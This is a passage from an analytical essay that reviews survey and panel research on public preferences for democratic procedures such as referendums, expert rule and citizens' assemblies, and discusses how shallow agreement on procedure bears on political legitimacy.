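Neblo and colleagues conclude that the sessions appealed most to people put off by ordinary politics. People with lower incomes were more likely to agree to take part, which is the reverse of the usual pattern for voting. People who disliked conflict were less likely to agree, but 60 percent of them still did. The results for actual attendance are more mixed. Those who came did not clearly differ from everyone else in income or education, so the sessions avoided the usual tilt towards the well-off and well-educated. But they did pay more attention to immigration and feel more capable of understanding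 and influencing politics, which makes them seem less like the alienated citizens the theory describes.

People who scored high on the stealth items were also more likely to accept the real invitation, although they are supposed to want little to do with politics. A hypothetical meeting with a member of Congress had not attracted them. Neblo and colleagues think that they learned something new from a real invitation. A person can assume that politicians don't care what anyone thinks, but it is harder to assume this about one who offers to talk on a specific date. When the researchers offered similar sessions with an immigration expert, stealth beliefs made no difference, as this explanation would predict.

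But stealth beliefs mostly predicted accepting the invitation. When Neblo and colleagues compared those who attended with everyone who did not, stealth beliefs no longer made a clear difference, while sunshine beliefs did. Acquiescence could explain some of the early enthusiasm, since people who agree with most statements may also accept most invitations. That would explain why two supposedly opposite sets of beliefs both predicted acceptance, though acquiescence should have had the same effect on invitations to meet the expert.

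The findings on trust in government count more clearly against Hibbing and Theiss-Morse. They expect people to leave decisions to officials they trust, yet those with more trust were more willing to take part. Nearly everyone who attended was glad they had, and 96 percent said they would like to do it again on another issue. But they had chosen to come, so their answers are weak evidence of how reluctant people would feel.

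The experiment is the best evidence that many people want more say and will go to some trouble to have it. It is weaker evidence of who they think should decide, because the members of Congress offered a conversation but still decided for themselves how to vote. A resident who spends an evening discussing the road with the council leader clearly wants the council to listen, but might be content to let it decide, or might leave determined to get a referendum.

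### Giving people time to think

If people improvise their views about process, arguments and time to think should change them. Goldberg, Wyss and Bächtiger (2019), in *Deliberating or Thinking (Twice) About Democratic Preferences*, tested this on 256 Germans in 2016. They assumed at the outset that most people's preferences about democracy are poorly formed.

Participants considered four ways of making a decision. Elected representatives could decide, citizens could vote on it directly, citizens could discuss it in an organised dialogue, or the process could combine all of these. The researchers applied them to two decisions, one about building a home for asylum seekers and one about speed limits to reduce air pollution. They then divided the participants at random into three groups:

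- One group read arguments for and against each procedure and could discuss them in an online forum.
- Another group read the same arguments but had no forum.
- The last group read only the descriptions of the procedures, and answered the same questions twice.

People with access to the discussion forum, whether they posted comments or only read them, ended up with much the same preferences as people who had only read the arguments or answered the questions twice. Goldberg and colleagues think this is because people's preferences already fitted their values. Before the experiment, those who valued public involvement favoured the procedures that offered it, and those who valued efficiency and delegation favoured elected representatives. They concluded that their initial assumption was wrong and that ordinary surveys may not be so misleading after all.

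This result supports the idea that people hold considered views, especially as it surprised the researchers. But each group had only about 85 members, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. A written forum that people visit when they like is also a mild form of discussion, and Muhlberger did see stealth beliefs weaken after organised discussions. Finally, people who want citizens to be more involved can be expected to prefer procedures that involve citizens, so a more demanding test is whether they can tell those procedures apart.

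People who were unhappy with the state of politics did badly on that test. They preferred every alternative to elected representatives, but did not distinguish between a direct vote, a dialogue and a combination of the two. In the river town, a direct vote would let the majority settle the matter in a day, while a dialogue might go on for months and end in advice that the council ignores. Someone who likes both equally, even after thinking about it twice, has a firm view about who should not decide but not much of one about what should happen instead. This fits Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's claim that demands for public involvement come from distrust of politicians. It also resembles what Niessen and colleagues found among French-speakers who thought their group had little influence.

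Participants as a whole most favored the combined procedure, and they wanted more public involvement in decisions that mattered more to them. *Democracy in the Twenty-First Century*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, generalizes from this, describing people as happy to delegate until an issue affects them strongly. If that is right, someone who gives different answers about different decisions may be applying one sensible rule.

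People's views seem less settled when a procedure is new to them. In *Where the grass is always greener*, Goldberg (2022) surveyed 2,039 Germans about citizens' forums, which are similar to citizens' assemblies, and randomly varied the forums' design. Support was moderate, and people preferred forums with limited powers and close ties to elected institutions. But their judgements changed when they knew more about the forums. A person may therefore have a lasting opinion about how much the public should be involved but still need to learn a good deal before forming one about a particular procedure.

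### Disagreeing in consistent ways

People who have thought about how a country should make decisions are unlikely to all agree, so considered views should produce patterns of disagreement. Landwehr and Steiner (2017), in *Where Democrats Disagree*, looked for these patterns in Germany. They suspected that near-unanimous support for basics such as free elections hides disputes about everything else.

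In 2015 researchers asked members of a large German survey panel to rate 17 statements that a good democrat could either accept or reject. Answers to most of the statements were spread across the whole scale. Using factor analysis on 2,484 people's answers, the researchers identified four outlooks. In the next round of the panel, about two months later, they asked which procedures people wanted, and each outlook was associated with a different choice.

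| Outlook | Typical belief | Preferred procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee | Governments should stick to their plans even against a majority | Elected parliaments alone |
| Anti-pluralist scepticism | Struggles between interest groups damage the common good | Expert commissions, and also referendums and citizen dialogues |
| Deliberative proceduralism | People must accept democratic decisions that go against their interests | Citizen dialogues |
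| Populist majoritarianism | Majority decisions apply even if they curtail minority rights | Referendums |

The delay makes these links more convincing, because few people would have remembered their earlier answers well enough to match them. The outlooks were also related to personality. For instance, people who enjoy thinking hard tended towards deliberative proceduralism and away from populist majoritarianism.

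A habit of agreeing can't have produced the trustee or populist outlooks, since people had to agree with some statements and disagree with others to score high. It could have produced some of the anti-pluralist scepticism, because people scored high on that by agreeing with all five of its main statements. One of these was that important decisions should come from deliberation rather than mere voting, and another was that discussion generally can't resolve conflicts. Landwehr and Steiner think these answers reflect a consistent distrust, and that people want every affected group to have a veto because they don't believe anyone will be persuaded. That may be right, but some of these people may simply agree with most things. The high scorers also wanted more of all three alternatives to parliament, much like the unhappy participants in the German experiment.

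Apart from that outlook, the findings suggest that many people have something like a theory of democracy, even if they would not call it one. These theories can conflict, which makes it hard to build on public agreement. A resident with a trustee outlook and a neighbour with a populist one will both tell an interviewer that they support democracy, but if they have thought about it, they will disagree about whether the town should vote on the road. More thought may only make the disagreement clearer. Landwehr and Steiner want societies to debate openly how they make decisions, and to revise their procedures from time to time, because no set of institutions can match everybody's idea of democracy.

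The answers of 2,450 Spaniards also had a clear structure. In *Participation, Representation and Expertise*, Font, Wojcieszak and Navarro (2015) used a stricter form of factor analysis, which specifies in advance which questions belong together and then tests whether the answers fit. They found separate attitudes to decisions by citizens, by representatives and by experts, as Bengtsson had in Finland. People who favoured citizens tended to be cooler on representatives, and this was the clearest relationship between the attitudes. Bengtsson had found little sign of this opposition. Spaniards, unlike Finns, may see the two as rivals, or the questions may have encouraged them to.

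Most people have never lived under a government of experts or voted in frequent referendums, so it is not obvious where their attitudes to either come from. Fernández-Martínez, Alarcón Pérez and Font Fábregas (2020), in *What drives process preferences?*, think that people judge an unfamiliar procedure by the people who would run it. They compared a 2011 survey of 2,454 Spaniards with a 2015 survey of 1,081 people in Andalusia, Spain's most populous region.

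In 2011, people were keener on referendums if they thought politicians were selfish, and also if they thought ordinary citizens were not. In 2015, people who considered citizens capable wanted more referendums, and people who considered experts capable were much more supportive of letting experts decide. So confidence in whoever would replace politicians mattered, as well as distrust of politicians. A thoughtful person might give such a reason, and it counts against the idea that people will accept any alternative. However, it is uncertain which attitude influences the other, since someone who already likes referendums has a motive to think well of voters.

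Parties also seem to shape these views. In 2011, Socialist voters were no more or less keen on referendums than comparable people. By 2015, Socialist voters were clearly less keen and voters for Podemos, a new left-wing party that had made public participation one of its main causes, were keener. Fernández-Martínez and colleagues expected this and think that parties both reflect such opinions and make them more prominent. Some supporters of referendums probably left the Socialists for Podemos, and some of those who stayed may have become less keen because a rival party supported the idea. A preference that someone adopts from a party may last only as long as the party's position does, though it is not necessarily shallow.

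### Objecting to how politicians argue

People's objections may also show what they value. *Do citizens care more about deliberative values than electoral democracy?* (2026) describes an experiment with 5,303 people in the United States, England, Germany and Italy. The experiment compared reactions to rhetoric that threatens free and fair elections with reactions to breaches of deliberative norms, the standards for how people should conduct a political argument. Scholars generally consider the threatening rhetoric the greater danger, but respondents disapproved significantly more of the breaches of deliberative norms. This was true in all four countries, and whether the offender was a candidate, a legislator or a journalist.

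Neblo and colleagues would expect people to care about the quality of debate, and the result is hard to reconcile with the view that the public regards all debate as a waste of time. But people who hate conflict might also condemn politicians for arguing badly, even though they would prefer no arguing at all. The comparison also depends on the examples, because people could easily disapprove more of a flagrant breach of good debate than of a veiled threat to an election.

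People with more populist attitudes were less tolerant of bad debate and more tolerant of threats to elections. They may think that elections are already rigged, or that a politician who attacks the electoral system is on their side. Either way, they expect politicians to argue honestly but are less protective of elections, which are how voters remove politicians from office.

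## Whether answers about procedure last over time

Suppose an interviewer asks a resident of the river town every year who should decide about the road. All four views allow the answer to change, but they differ on when. If the resident mainly wants to stop politicians from serving themselves, as Hibbing and Theiss-Morse believe, support for a referendum should last as long as the distrust behind it. If the resident makes up an answer on the spot, it should vary from year to year in no consistent direction. If the resident wants to win, the answer should stay the same until they learn something about who is likely to win, and then shift to whichever procedure favors their side on the road. If the resident has a considered view, the answer should also mostly stay the same, and a resident who changes it should be able to give a reason.

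It matters who changes their answer and in which direction, as well as how many people do. Only a panel survey, which questions the same people more than once, can show this. If 60 out of 100 residents want a referendum this year and 60 want one next year, they may be the same 60, or 30 may have stopped wanting one while 30 others started.

In *Neither a Trait nor Wildly Fluctuating*, Schimpf, Wuttke and Schoen (2023) measured the populist attitudes of 5,333 people in Germany six times between August 2017 and March 2021. The average score hardly changed, but 67 percent of people switched at least once between agreeing with populist ideas, disagreeing with them and doing neither.

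### Changed minds and noisy answers

People can change their answer to a question without changing their mind, because they misread it, hesitate between "agree" and "strongly agree", or tick the wrong box. Researchers call this measurement error. A question's reliability is the share of the variation in its answers that reflects real differences between people rather than measurement error.

Take an invented example. Researchers ask people twice, a year apart, how much they favour referendums, and the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.50. (A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the first answers were no guide to the second.) The question has a reliability of 0.70 both times. Noise in either interview lowers the correlation, according to this formula:

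observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability in first interview × reliability in second interview)

The underlying correlation is therefore 0.50 / 0.70, or about 0.71. People's opinions were a good deal steadier than their answers.

This calculation assumes that the noise in each interview is random and unrelated to people's real opinions or to the noise in the other interview, and that the question means the same thing both times. People bring the habit of agreeing to both interviews, which breaks these assumptions and makes opinions look steadier than they are. The result also depends heavily on the reliability figure. The underlying correlation would be 0.56 with a reliability of 0.90, but 1 with a reliability of 0.50, in which case all of the apparent change would be noise.

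A third interview can help researchers estimate reliability, because real change builds up over time and noise does not. Suppose answers correlate at 0.50 between the first and second interviews, 0.50 between the second and third, and 0.36 between the first and third. As long as later changes don't tend to reverse earlier ones, the reliability is 0.50 × 0.50 / 0.36, or about 0.70. If the correlation between the first and third interviews were also 0.50, the reliability would be 0.50, and nobody's underlying position would have changed.

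Converse's interviews produced roughly that pattern. The formula can't settle his argument with his critics, because it measures the amount of noise but not its source.

A correlation also misses any change that everybody shares. If every resident became one point keener on referendums, the correlation would still be 1.

### How steady the answers are

Schimpf and colleagues studied populist attitudes, which are related to process preferences but distinct from them. To score high, a person had to be hostile to elites, think of ordinary people as good and united, and want the people to rule. Scores in the first interview correlated at 0.71 with scores a few months later and at 0.59 with scores in the last interview, three and a half years later.

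If hardly anyone's real views changed in the first few months, the reliability was about 0.71, and the underlying correlation over the whole period was about 0.59 / 0.71, or 0.83. The 0.83 figure is probably a little high, because a federal election in those months may have changed some people's views.

The average change from one interview to the next was only 0.41 points on a five-point scale, so by this measure people look much steadier than the 67 percent who switched would suggest. Someone close to a boundary can cross it with a small change. But a test by Schimpf and colleagues indicated that random error could not explain all of the switching.

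Three of their nine statements were about procedure, including one that the people should have the final say on the most important issues through referendums. Answers to these three were somewhat steadier than the overall populism scores, with a correlation of about 0.69 even over the longest interval. Still, 61 percent of people crossed a boundary at least once, compared with 39 percent when asked how interested they were in politics and 85 percent when asked about the economy. The panel members were more involved in politics than most Germans, so the general public's answers are probably less steady.

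Between 856 and 1,180 members of a Dutch panel answered more direct questions about procedures in each of three rounds, in March 2017, May 2019 and June 2020. For two statements in favour of referendums, lasting differences between people accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in answers. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.70 between any two rounds, before correcting for noise. If people had made up a new answer each time, the correlation would have been near zero.

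The equivalent figure was about 60 percent for electing the prime minister directly, 48 percent for having a strong leader who bends the rules, and 43 percent for letting an elected parliament make the decisions. People were least steady about the system they live under, perhaps because they rarely think of it as a choice. Or nearly everyone may have been mildly in favour of it, in which case small changes in their answers would account for much of the variation.

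### What Germans learned from Brexit

A preference can last for years because nothing happens to test it. In June 2016 British voters chose to leave the European Union, which gave supporters of European integration everywhere a reason to reconsider their views on referendums.

Between 2013 and 2018, researchers repeatedly surveyed the same 2,725 eligible voters in Germany online. In seven of the rounds, they asked whether citizens should be able to initiate binding national referendums, which the German constitution allows only in exceptional circumstances. They scored the answers from 0 (disagree) to 4 (agree). In 2013, they also asked whether European integration should go further, so the 2016 Brexit vote could not have influenced those answers.

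Among people who wanted more European integration, average support for referendums fell from 2.75 in October 2015 to 2.41 in October 2016. It had not been falling beforehand, and it did not recover afterwards. Among people who wanted less integration, support stayed roughly flat over the same year. The gap between the two groups grew from 0.33 points in July 2013 to 0.93 points in September 2017. Despite this divergence, the average for the whole sample stayed between about 2.8 and 3.0 throughout.

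Support for referendums fell more among people who favoured integration more strongly, dropping by about 0.7 points among those most in favour. The pattern was clearest among people who had correctly answered at least eight of nine factual questions about politics. Among the less informed, only those who strongly favoured integration clearly changed their answers.

What people had said about Europe three years earlier predicted who would turn against referendums. Nonattitudes are a poor explanation for this. People with no opinion on referendums would have become more supportive about as often as less supportive, whatever they thought of Europe. Nonattitudes should also be most common among people who know little about politics, but the change was least clear in that group.

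Instrumental support explains the pattern better. Pro-Europeans had seen a majority vote against something they cared about, and they became less willing to let majorities decide in their own country. Well-informed opponents of integration did not turn against referendums, although they would also have heard about the misinformation in the British campaign. This suggests that pro-Europeans were not reacting to the misinformation, which would have been a more principled reason. The results were almost the same when the researchers controlled for how people had intended to vote before the referendum, so people were not simply following their parties.

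The instrumental explanation doesn't fully explain why opponents of integration did not become keener on referendums after one had just gone their way. Brexit may also not be the only cause of the fall in support among pro-Europeans, because Dutch voters had rejected the European Union's agreement with Ukraine a couple of months earlier.

The unwelcome result weakened pro-Europeans' support for referendums, but their average support remained above the midpoint of the scale. However, the result was in another country, and a German who dislikes Brexit is not affected by it as directly as a resident who loses the road vote is affected by the road.

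The change also casts doubt on one piece of evidence for intrinsic support. Werner, and Harms and Landwehr, measured a general liking for referendums, but the German panel suggests that this liking partly reflects how recent referendums have turned out.

Brummel's finding that losers become less supportive of referendums comes from repeated surveys around five votes in Bavaria, Finland and the Netherlands, so it concerns people who had taken part themselves. As in Germany after Brexit, Brummel found little sign that winners became more supportive. Each referendum would reduce public support for referendums if losers never regained theirs, but the same people do not always lose, and these surveys mainly show what happens soon after a vote.

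*Referendums* (2020) compares surveys from 2012 and 2017 in Switzerland, the Netherlands, Britain and Hungary. Overall support for referendums fell in all four countries. It fell among people who were well off, satisfied with politics and in favour of immigration, and stayed much the same among others. This is what we would expect if people on the losing side of recent referendums had come to like the procedure less. But the respondents were different in each year, so the surveys can't show that any individual changed their mind.

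Americans' views about limits on presidential power also seem to depend on who is winning. Democracy Fund's *Democracy Hypocrisy* (2023) tracked the same people through several surveys. About 27 percent consistently supported democratic norms, according to a passage from the report quoted in AlterNet's *'Sobering' study shows Americans 'disregard' democratic principles when it's convenient*. The figure fell to 8 percent when the researchers included answers about imaginary cases of a president acting alone.

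Figures like these are bound to be low when a single lapse counts against a person. Someone who gives the democratic answer nine times out of ten has only a 28 percent chance of giving it twelve times in a row. The direction of the changes is more informative. Democracy Fund's *Democracy Hypocrisy Report Video Transcript* describes a "partisan double standard" in which support for limits on executive power changes from one president to the next.

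### Experts before and after the pandemic

Events can also change people's views in ways that have less to do with winning. Amat, Arenas and colleagues (2025), in *Pandemics meet democracy*, surveyed Spaniards eight times between January 2020, just before the Covid-19 outbreak in Europe, and January 2024. They asked whether experts rather than politicians should decide which policies are best, a question close to one of the stealth items. They also asked whether politicians should treat public problems as technical ones, and whether respondents would vote for a party that had governed well over one that shared their ideas.

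Average support for these technocratic positions rose by about 10 percent, or a quarter of a standard deviation, between January and March 2020. Four years later, when the pandemic was no longer part of daily life, support was still clearly higher than in January 2020. This rise may partly explain why Rauh and colleagues' respondents, some of whom were Spanish, put consulting experts first in November 2021.

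People's views about emergency powers were less stable. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to read about one threat, either Covid-19, climate change or international terrorism. In March 2020, people who read about Covid-19 were more willing to accept limits on individual liberty than people who read about the other threats, by more than two points on a scale from 0 to 10. They were also more willing to unite around a strong leader. Both differences faded, and by January 2024 Covid-19 had become the least persuasive reason for either.

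Amat and colleagues think the pandemic taught people that expertise was more valuable than they had realised, while their views on liberty changed with the level of danger. They also suggest that parties may have sustained the new preference by adapting to it. Either way, random answers wouldn't produce an average that jumps and stays up. But only one of the eight surveys took place before the pandemic, so if support for experts happened to be unusually low that month, the later rise would look more lasting than it was.

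People who are asked the same question repeatedly may also answer consistently because they remember what they said last time. *Supporting information for “Pandemics meet democracy”* compares newcomers with people who had answered before. The repeat respondents stuck to their opinions slightly more, but the newcomers' answers also showed a lasting rise.

The panel also gives some support to Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's view that people care more about honest politicians than skilful ones. After the outbreak, the share of people who considered competence a politician's most important quality rose by about half (7 percentage points), while the share who chose honesty fell by about a fifth (10 points). These figures imply that competence rose from roughly 14 to 21 percent and honesty fell from roughly 50 to 40 percent, so honesty stayed well ahead even in an emergency that made competence look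 vital.

### Lasting distrust and falling trust

If people want referendums because they distrust politicians, their support should last as long as their distrust does. The Dutch researchers tested this by separating people whose trust in parliament, government and parties was low throughout the three years from people whose trust fell during that time.

In comparisons between people, each step down the trust scale was associated with 0.28 points more support for referendums on important decisions. When one person's trust fell by a step, that person's support rose by only 0.04 points. Support for referendums therefore seems to be linked to long-standing distrust much more than to a recent loss of trust.

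Random error in the answers probably exaggerates the difference. Averaging someone's answers over three interviews cancels out much of the error, while a change between two interviews contains the error from both. People who always distrust politicians may also differ from others in some other way that makes them like referendums. Comparing each person's answers over time removes such lasting differences, and the remaining effect is small.

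Low trust did not make people keener on a strong leader who bends the rules, so distrustful people don't seem to welcome every alternative to ordinary politics. *Pushing and Pulling* (2025) reports similar results from three-round panel surveys in Britain, the Netherlands, Sweden and Portugal. Distrust turned people away from representative democracy and mainly towards direct democracy. It had mixed effects on support for government by experts and mostly negative effects on support for authoritarian rule.

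The shift towards direct democracy was particularly strong among supporters of populist parties and among people who felt able to influence politics. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's theory does not obviously explain why feeling able to influence politics should matter, so that finding fits better with the view that many people want more say.

Kelly (2025), in *Political distrust and preferences for regime type*, reaches a different conclusion about authoritarian rule. Combining panel data with experiments, Kelly finds that distrust makes people less supportive of democracy and more supportive of authoritarian government. The findings may differ because researchers describe authoritarian government differently or follow people for different lengths of time. The Loop's *Is democracy being eroded from within?* describes a study that used British panel surveys from 2016 to 2024 to find out whether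 discontent has effects that take more than a few years to appear.

Some people's trust in politics stays much the same over the years while other people's goes up and down, according to *Stable or variable distrust*, which used fifteen rounds of a Dutch panel between 2008 and 2023. Two residents may both want a referendum because they distrust the council, even if one has distrusted every council for fifteen years and the other is angry about last month's parking charges.

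### The missing panel on stealth democracy

Apparently, no one has published a panel survey in which the same people answered the four stealth democracy items more than once. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse got similar totals in 1998 and 2015, but from different people.

Lavezzolo and Ramiro (2017), in *Stealth democracy and the support for new and challenger parties*, used the items in a single Spanish survey in 2015. People who agreed with them were more likely to support Ciudadanos, a new centre-right party that promised political reform without much more public participation, and less likely to support Podemos, which promised more participation. The answers were therefore probably not random, but a single survey can't show whether they would last.

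The nearest substitutes are panel surveys about experts. Amat and colleagues ran one, and *Technocratic Attitudes in COVID-19 Times* describes another, which surveyed Spaniards once before the pandemic and once during it. Neither can show whether people keep the same opinions about compromise or about politicians who talk too much.

To fill the gap, researchers would need to ask the stealth items at least three times, perhaps a month apart and then a year apart, so that they could estimate the noise. They could give a random half of the respondents reversed statements, to measure the habit of agreeing. Ideally the panel would also span a change of government, because the four views predict different reactions to one:

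- If people want government to work out of sight, their answers should stay much the same whichever party takes office, once researchers allow for noise.
- If people improvise, their answers should be only weakly related after a month, and hardly any less so after a year.
- If people want their own side to win, supporters of the new government should become keener on politicians who stop talking and act, and supporters of the old one should become less keen.
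- If people agree with the stealth items only because they have given up on the politicians they have, as Neblo and colleagues suggest, agreement should fall among those who come to trust politicians more.

The researchers would also need a new question about politicians who profit from their decisions, which none of the four stealth items mentions.

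## What shallow agreement on procedure can and cannot justify

Even a perfect panel survey would not settle what people's agreement is worth. Suppose a resident of the river town tells an interviewer every year that the council should decide about the road. The resident may never have thought about it, and may go along with the council because it has always dealt with roads. This is unexamined acceptance, which political theorists often call acquiescence, though it is different from the habit of agreeing with survey statements. The resident may instead have compared the council with a referendum and with the engineers and decided that the council is best, which is endorsement on reflection. Or the resident may be committed to the council, and would accept its decision even if it built a road they hate.

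People can be committed to a procedure without having reflected on it, as when someone who grew up respecting the council accepts everything it decides without asking why. Thinking hard about who should decide doesn't guarantee commitment either, because a resident may be thinking mostly about who will win.

### What theories of legitimacy require

A procedure is legitimate, roughly, if it has the right to make decisions for people, including people who dislike the result. Philosophers disagree about how much legitimacy depends on what those people think.

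Some hold that a government is legitimate if it promotes justice, in which case the town's procedure needs enough cooperation to function but nobody's approval. David Estlund's theory, epistemic proceduralism, holds that democratic procedures have authority because reasonable people could accept them as fair and because they tend to produce good decisions. The theory requires that people could accept the procedure, not that they say in a survey that they do. Williams, who criticises Estlund in a doctoral thesis at Durham University, adds that the public must be able to become reasonably confident that those in charge are legitimate.

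Other theories base a procedure's authority on consent. If that consent must be actual, people have to know what they are consenting to, so unexamined acceptance is not enough. Few people have ever consented to their government in that sense, so Klosko, in *An Empirical Approach to Political Liberalism*, takes the requirement to be hypothetical, meaning that citizens would consent if they had the chance.

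Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, asks for deeper agreement, which people's considered convictions support "on due reflection" and which survives changes in who holds power. He doesn't expect everyone to agree, but he thinks a lasting democracy needs willing support from a substantial majority of at least its politically active citizens.

Political scientists who study why governments last, by contrast, care much more about whether people put up with decisions they dislike than about whether those people have thought about why they do.

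### Why shallow agreement might be enough

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse defend people who would rather leave politics to others. They write that theorists have believed for at least 150 years that taking part in politics improves decisions and people and makes government more legitimate. They ask why making people do something they dislike should have any of these effects, and they found no credible evidence that it does. Some research suggested that taking part made things worse. They conclude that it "makes perfect sense" to avoid a distasteful activity and to not want to be taken advantage of. People who hire an accountant behave in much the same way, wanting someone honest but not wanting to hear the technical details.

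More recently, nearly everyone who attended Neblo and colleagues' online sessions with members of Congress wanted to take part again, although they had all volunteered. But even if participation is worthwhile, the argument still holds if delegation is a reasonable choice, as it surely is for many busy people.

A resident who wants to leave a decision about a road to the engineers can give up their own say, but not their neighbour's. If 60 percent of the town would leave the decision to the engineers and 40 percent want a referendum, the engineers have authority over the 40 percent only if there is a further reason why a majority is entitled to choose who decides.

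Hibbing and Theiss-Morse also don't argue that people should get the stealth democracy they want. They find the wish understandable but are "not convinced" that it is wise. In their view, people are wrong to think that the common good would be obvious if nobody were selfish. Honest residents who own no land beside the river can still disagree about the road. They therefore recommend teaching people that disagreement among well-meaning citizens is normal. They would encourage participation among people who understand this and, "as heretical as it may seem", discourage it among people who don't.

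Another argument is that a procedure can be good whether or not it is popular. Few residents will have an opinion on whether a councillor who owns land along the route should leave the room before the vote, but the rule is sensible and the council doesn't need a survey to adopt it. The argument works well for rules that almost anyone would accept after a moment's thought, but badly for the choice between engineers and a referendum, where both sides have good reasons. It also makes public approval irrelevant, so a council that relies on it can't also cite its poll numbers as a justification.

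The remaining argument is that quiet acceptance keeps institutions working. In *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support*, Easton (1975) returned to his distinction of ten years earlier between specific support, which is satisfaction with what the current authorities are doing, and diffuse support, "a reservoir of favorable attitudes or good will" that helps people tolerate decisions they oppose. A council that had to win over every resident before each decision would decide very little, but diffuse support lets it keep working when people complain.

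Klosko thinks Americans widely support their political institutions. In a 1992 telephone survey he cites, 88 percent approved of Congress, 94 percent of the Supreme Court and 96 percent of the presidency, and only 8 percent disapproved of the basic constitutional structure. In 1996, 80 percent answered positively when asked whether they should support the American system of government, and 9 percent answered negatively.

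People who approve of an institution in a survey may not tolerate a decision they hate, though. Easton cites British research which found that people's answers about trusting government depended heavily on their opinion of whoever was in office. Disobedience is also an imperfect measure of support. Easton observes that people might bitterly oppose and ignore one law but still support the state legislature that passed it.

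The reservoir of support can also run low. Writing soon after the Watergate scandal, Easton worried that Americans might be moving from distrust of one president to distrust of all presidents, a shift that could be "traumatic for a system". Support also takes time to build, because people learn some of their trust in childhood and gain some from watching an institution perform. An untried procedure has no such support, so quiet acceptance is a much better reason to keep a working council than to replace it with something new.

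### Why it might not be

Rawls calls some political agreements a mere modus vivendi, like a treaty between two hostile states. Each state keeps to the treaty only as long as breaking it would hurt its interests. His example is religious toleration in the sixteenth century. Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy, so either side would have abandoned toleration once it was strong enough to win.

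Rawls contrasts this with an overlapping consensus, in which people with different beliefs support the same principles for their own moral reasons. One person may support them because their religion teaches that faith must be free, and another because they value individual liberty. Rawls tells the two kinds of agreement apart by asking whether each group would still support the principles if it became dominant.

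Suppose the river town's drivers and anglers agree to let the council decide about the road because neither side is confident of winning a referendum. Then a new housing estate brings in a thousand more drivers. If the drivers now demand a referendum, the agreement was a modus vivendi. Surveys by Werner and by Harms and Landwehr suggest that some real agreements would break down this way, since people who expected to be in the majority were keener on a referendum.

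Rawls proposes testing whether drivers who lose a council vote would still respect the council if they no longer had to. This differs from testing whether they accept the result, which they may do because they are too weak to do anything else.

Rawls objects to a modus vivendi because it depends on the balance of power. His objection holds even if the parties have thought carefully about their agreement, as they may when negotiating a treaty. He also accepts that many citizens, perhaps most, support their society's basic principles without working out how these fit with their other beliefs. His view therefore gives less support than it might seem to for the idea that everyone must reflect on a procedure before it can be legitimate.

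Rawls also thinks a modus vivendi can turn into something better. People first accepted toleration reluctantly, because the alternative was endless civil war. Once institutions protected everyone's basic rights, losing power became less frightening. Each side saw the other keep to the terms, and trust grew. When people noticed a conflict between toleration and their religion, many could adjust their religious views, because most people's beliefs are loose enough to allow it. He calls this a conjecture and expects the change to take generations.

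Cohen (1994), in *Pluralism and Proceduralism*, suggests how elections might help deepen shallow agreement. Socialist parties began the twentieth century as parties of industrial workers, whom they expected to become the majority. When that didn't happen, they had to appeal to everyone to win, and so began to address all citizens as equals. If these accounts are right, shallow agreement may be a good place to start. But it deepens through years of living under an institution that works, and people who have only answered a survey question haven't had that experience.

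Another objection is that people can agree to an abstraction without agreeing to any particular application of it. Someone who agrees to sell a house for "a fair price" hasn't accepted any offer. Rawls similarly calls agreement on principles of justice "worthless" unless people also agree on how to reason and weigh evidence when applying them.

The objection can go too far, because all consent leaves something open. A patient who agrees to an operation hasn't approved every stitch. The surgeon may choose the stitches because the patient would not have refused the operation over them, but may not remove a different organ. So it matters whether people would withdraw their approval over the choice between engineers, a referendum and the council, and their general approval of "a fair process" doesn't show whether they would.

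Shallow agreement on procedure also leaves a lot of power with whoever writes the question. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse concede that their own scale, which runs from decisions by the people to decisions by elected officials, gives the "inaccurate impression" that people want to be more involved, because it leaves out decision makers who have nothing to gain. If two careful researchers can give a false impression this way, a government that wants a particular answer could do so much more easily.

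### Eighty-five percent for "a fair and open process"

Suppose 85 percent of the river town approve of "a fair and open process" for deciding about the road, but they split evenly when asked whether that process should be a panel of experts, a referendum or a citizens' assembly. Each option is then the first choice of about 28 percent of the town.

The three groups may not mean the same thing by "fair". People who want experts may be thinking of impartiality, and people who want a referendum may be thinking of an equal say for everyone. Those who want an assembly may care most that both sides get a proper hearing. The word is popular partly because each group can give it a different meaning.

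The 85 percent still gives the council a strong reason not to settle the matter in private, and it gives residents a standard to hold the council to. But it would be false to announce that the public had chosen the experts.

To find out whether the council may pick one of the three anyway, an interviewer could ask residents which of them they would accept if the decision went against them. If nearly all of the 85 percent would accept any of the three, the defenders of shallow agreement are right that the council can choose, as a surgeon chooses the stitches. If people would accept only their own favourite, then whichever process the council picks, about 57 percent of the town will have approved of "a fair and open process" and got one that they reject. The original survey results would be the same in both cases.

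The council might try to settle the matter by asking residents to compare the options two at a time. Suppose the three groups rank them like this:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Experts | Referendum | Assembly |
| B | Referendum | Assembly | Experts |
| C | Assembly | Experts | Referendum |

Two-thirds of these people prefer experts to a referendum, two-thirds prefer a referendum to an assembly, and two-thirds prefer an assembly to experts. If the council asks about two options and then pits the winner against the third, the third always wins. An official who favors experts can save them for the second round and then truthfully report that they won by two to one.

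The rankings may not form a cycle. If everyone who wanted experts or an assembly ranked the referendum second, it would beat either rival by two to one, whatever the order of the votes, and would be a real compromise. But nobody can tell whether the town has a cycle or a compromise without asking people for their full rankings.

Holding a vote on which procedure to use doesn't avoid the problem either, since residents who think voting is the wrong way to decide about roads may also think it is the wrong way to choose a procedure. An institution that people already accept can help. If residents are used to the council making such choices, they may let it choose among the three procedures. That relies on the goodwill the council has already built up, not on the 85 percent.

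### Whether procedure is still safer ground than substance

Someone who accepts that agreement on procedure is shallow could still argue that people agree more on procedure than on anything else. The philosopher Stuart Hampshire held that people with opposed moralities will never agree on which outcomes are just, but can agree on a fair way of arguing about them. In his view, people can reasonably insist on being heard, but not on winning.

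Klosko reaches a similar conclusion from surveys showing high approval of American institutions but reluctance to grant rights to disliked groups. In surveys from 1978 to 1987, only about half of Americans and Britons would let the group they liked least make a public speech, and about a third would let it hold a rally. He concludes that political principles most citizens could accept would centre on democratic procedure, with a reduced set of rights.

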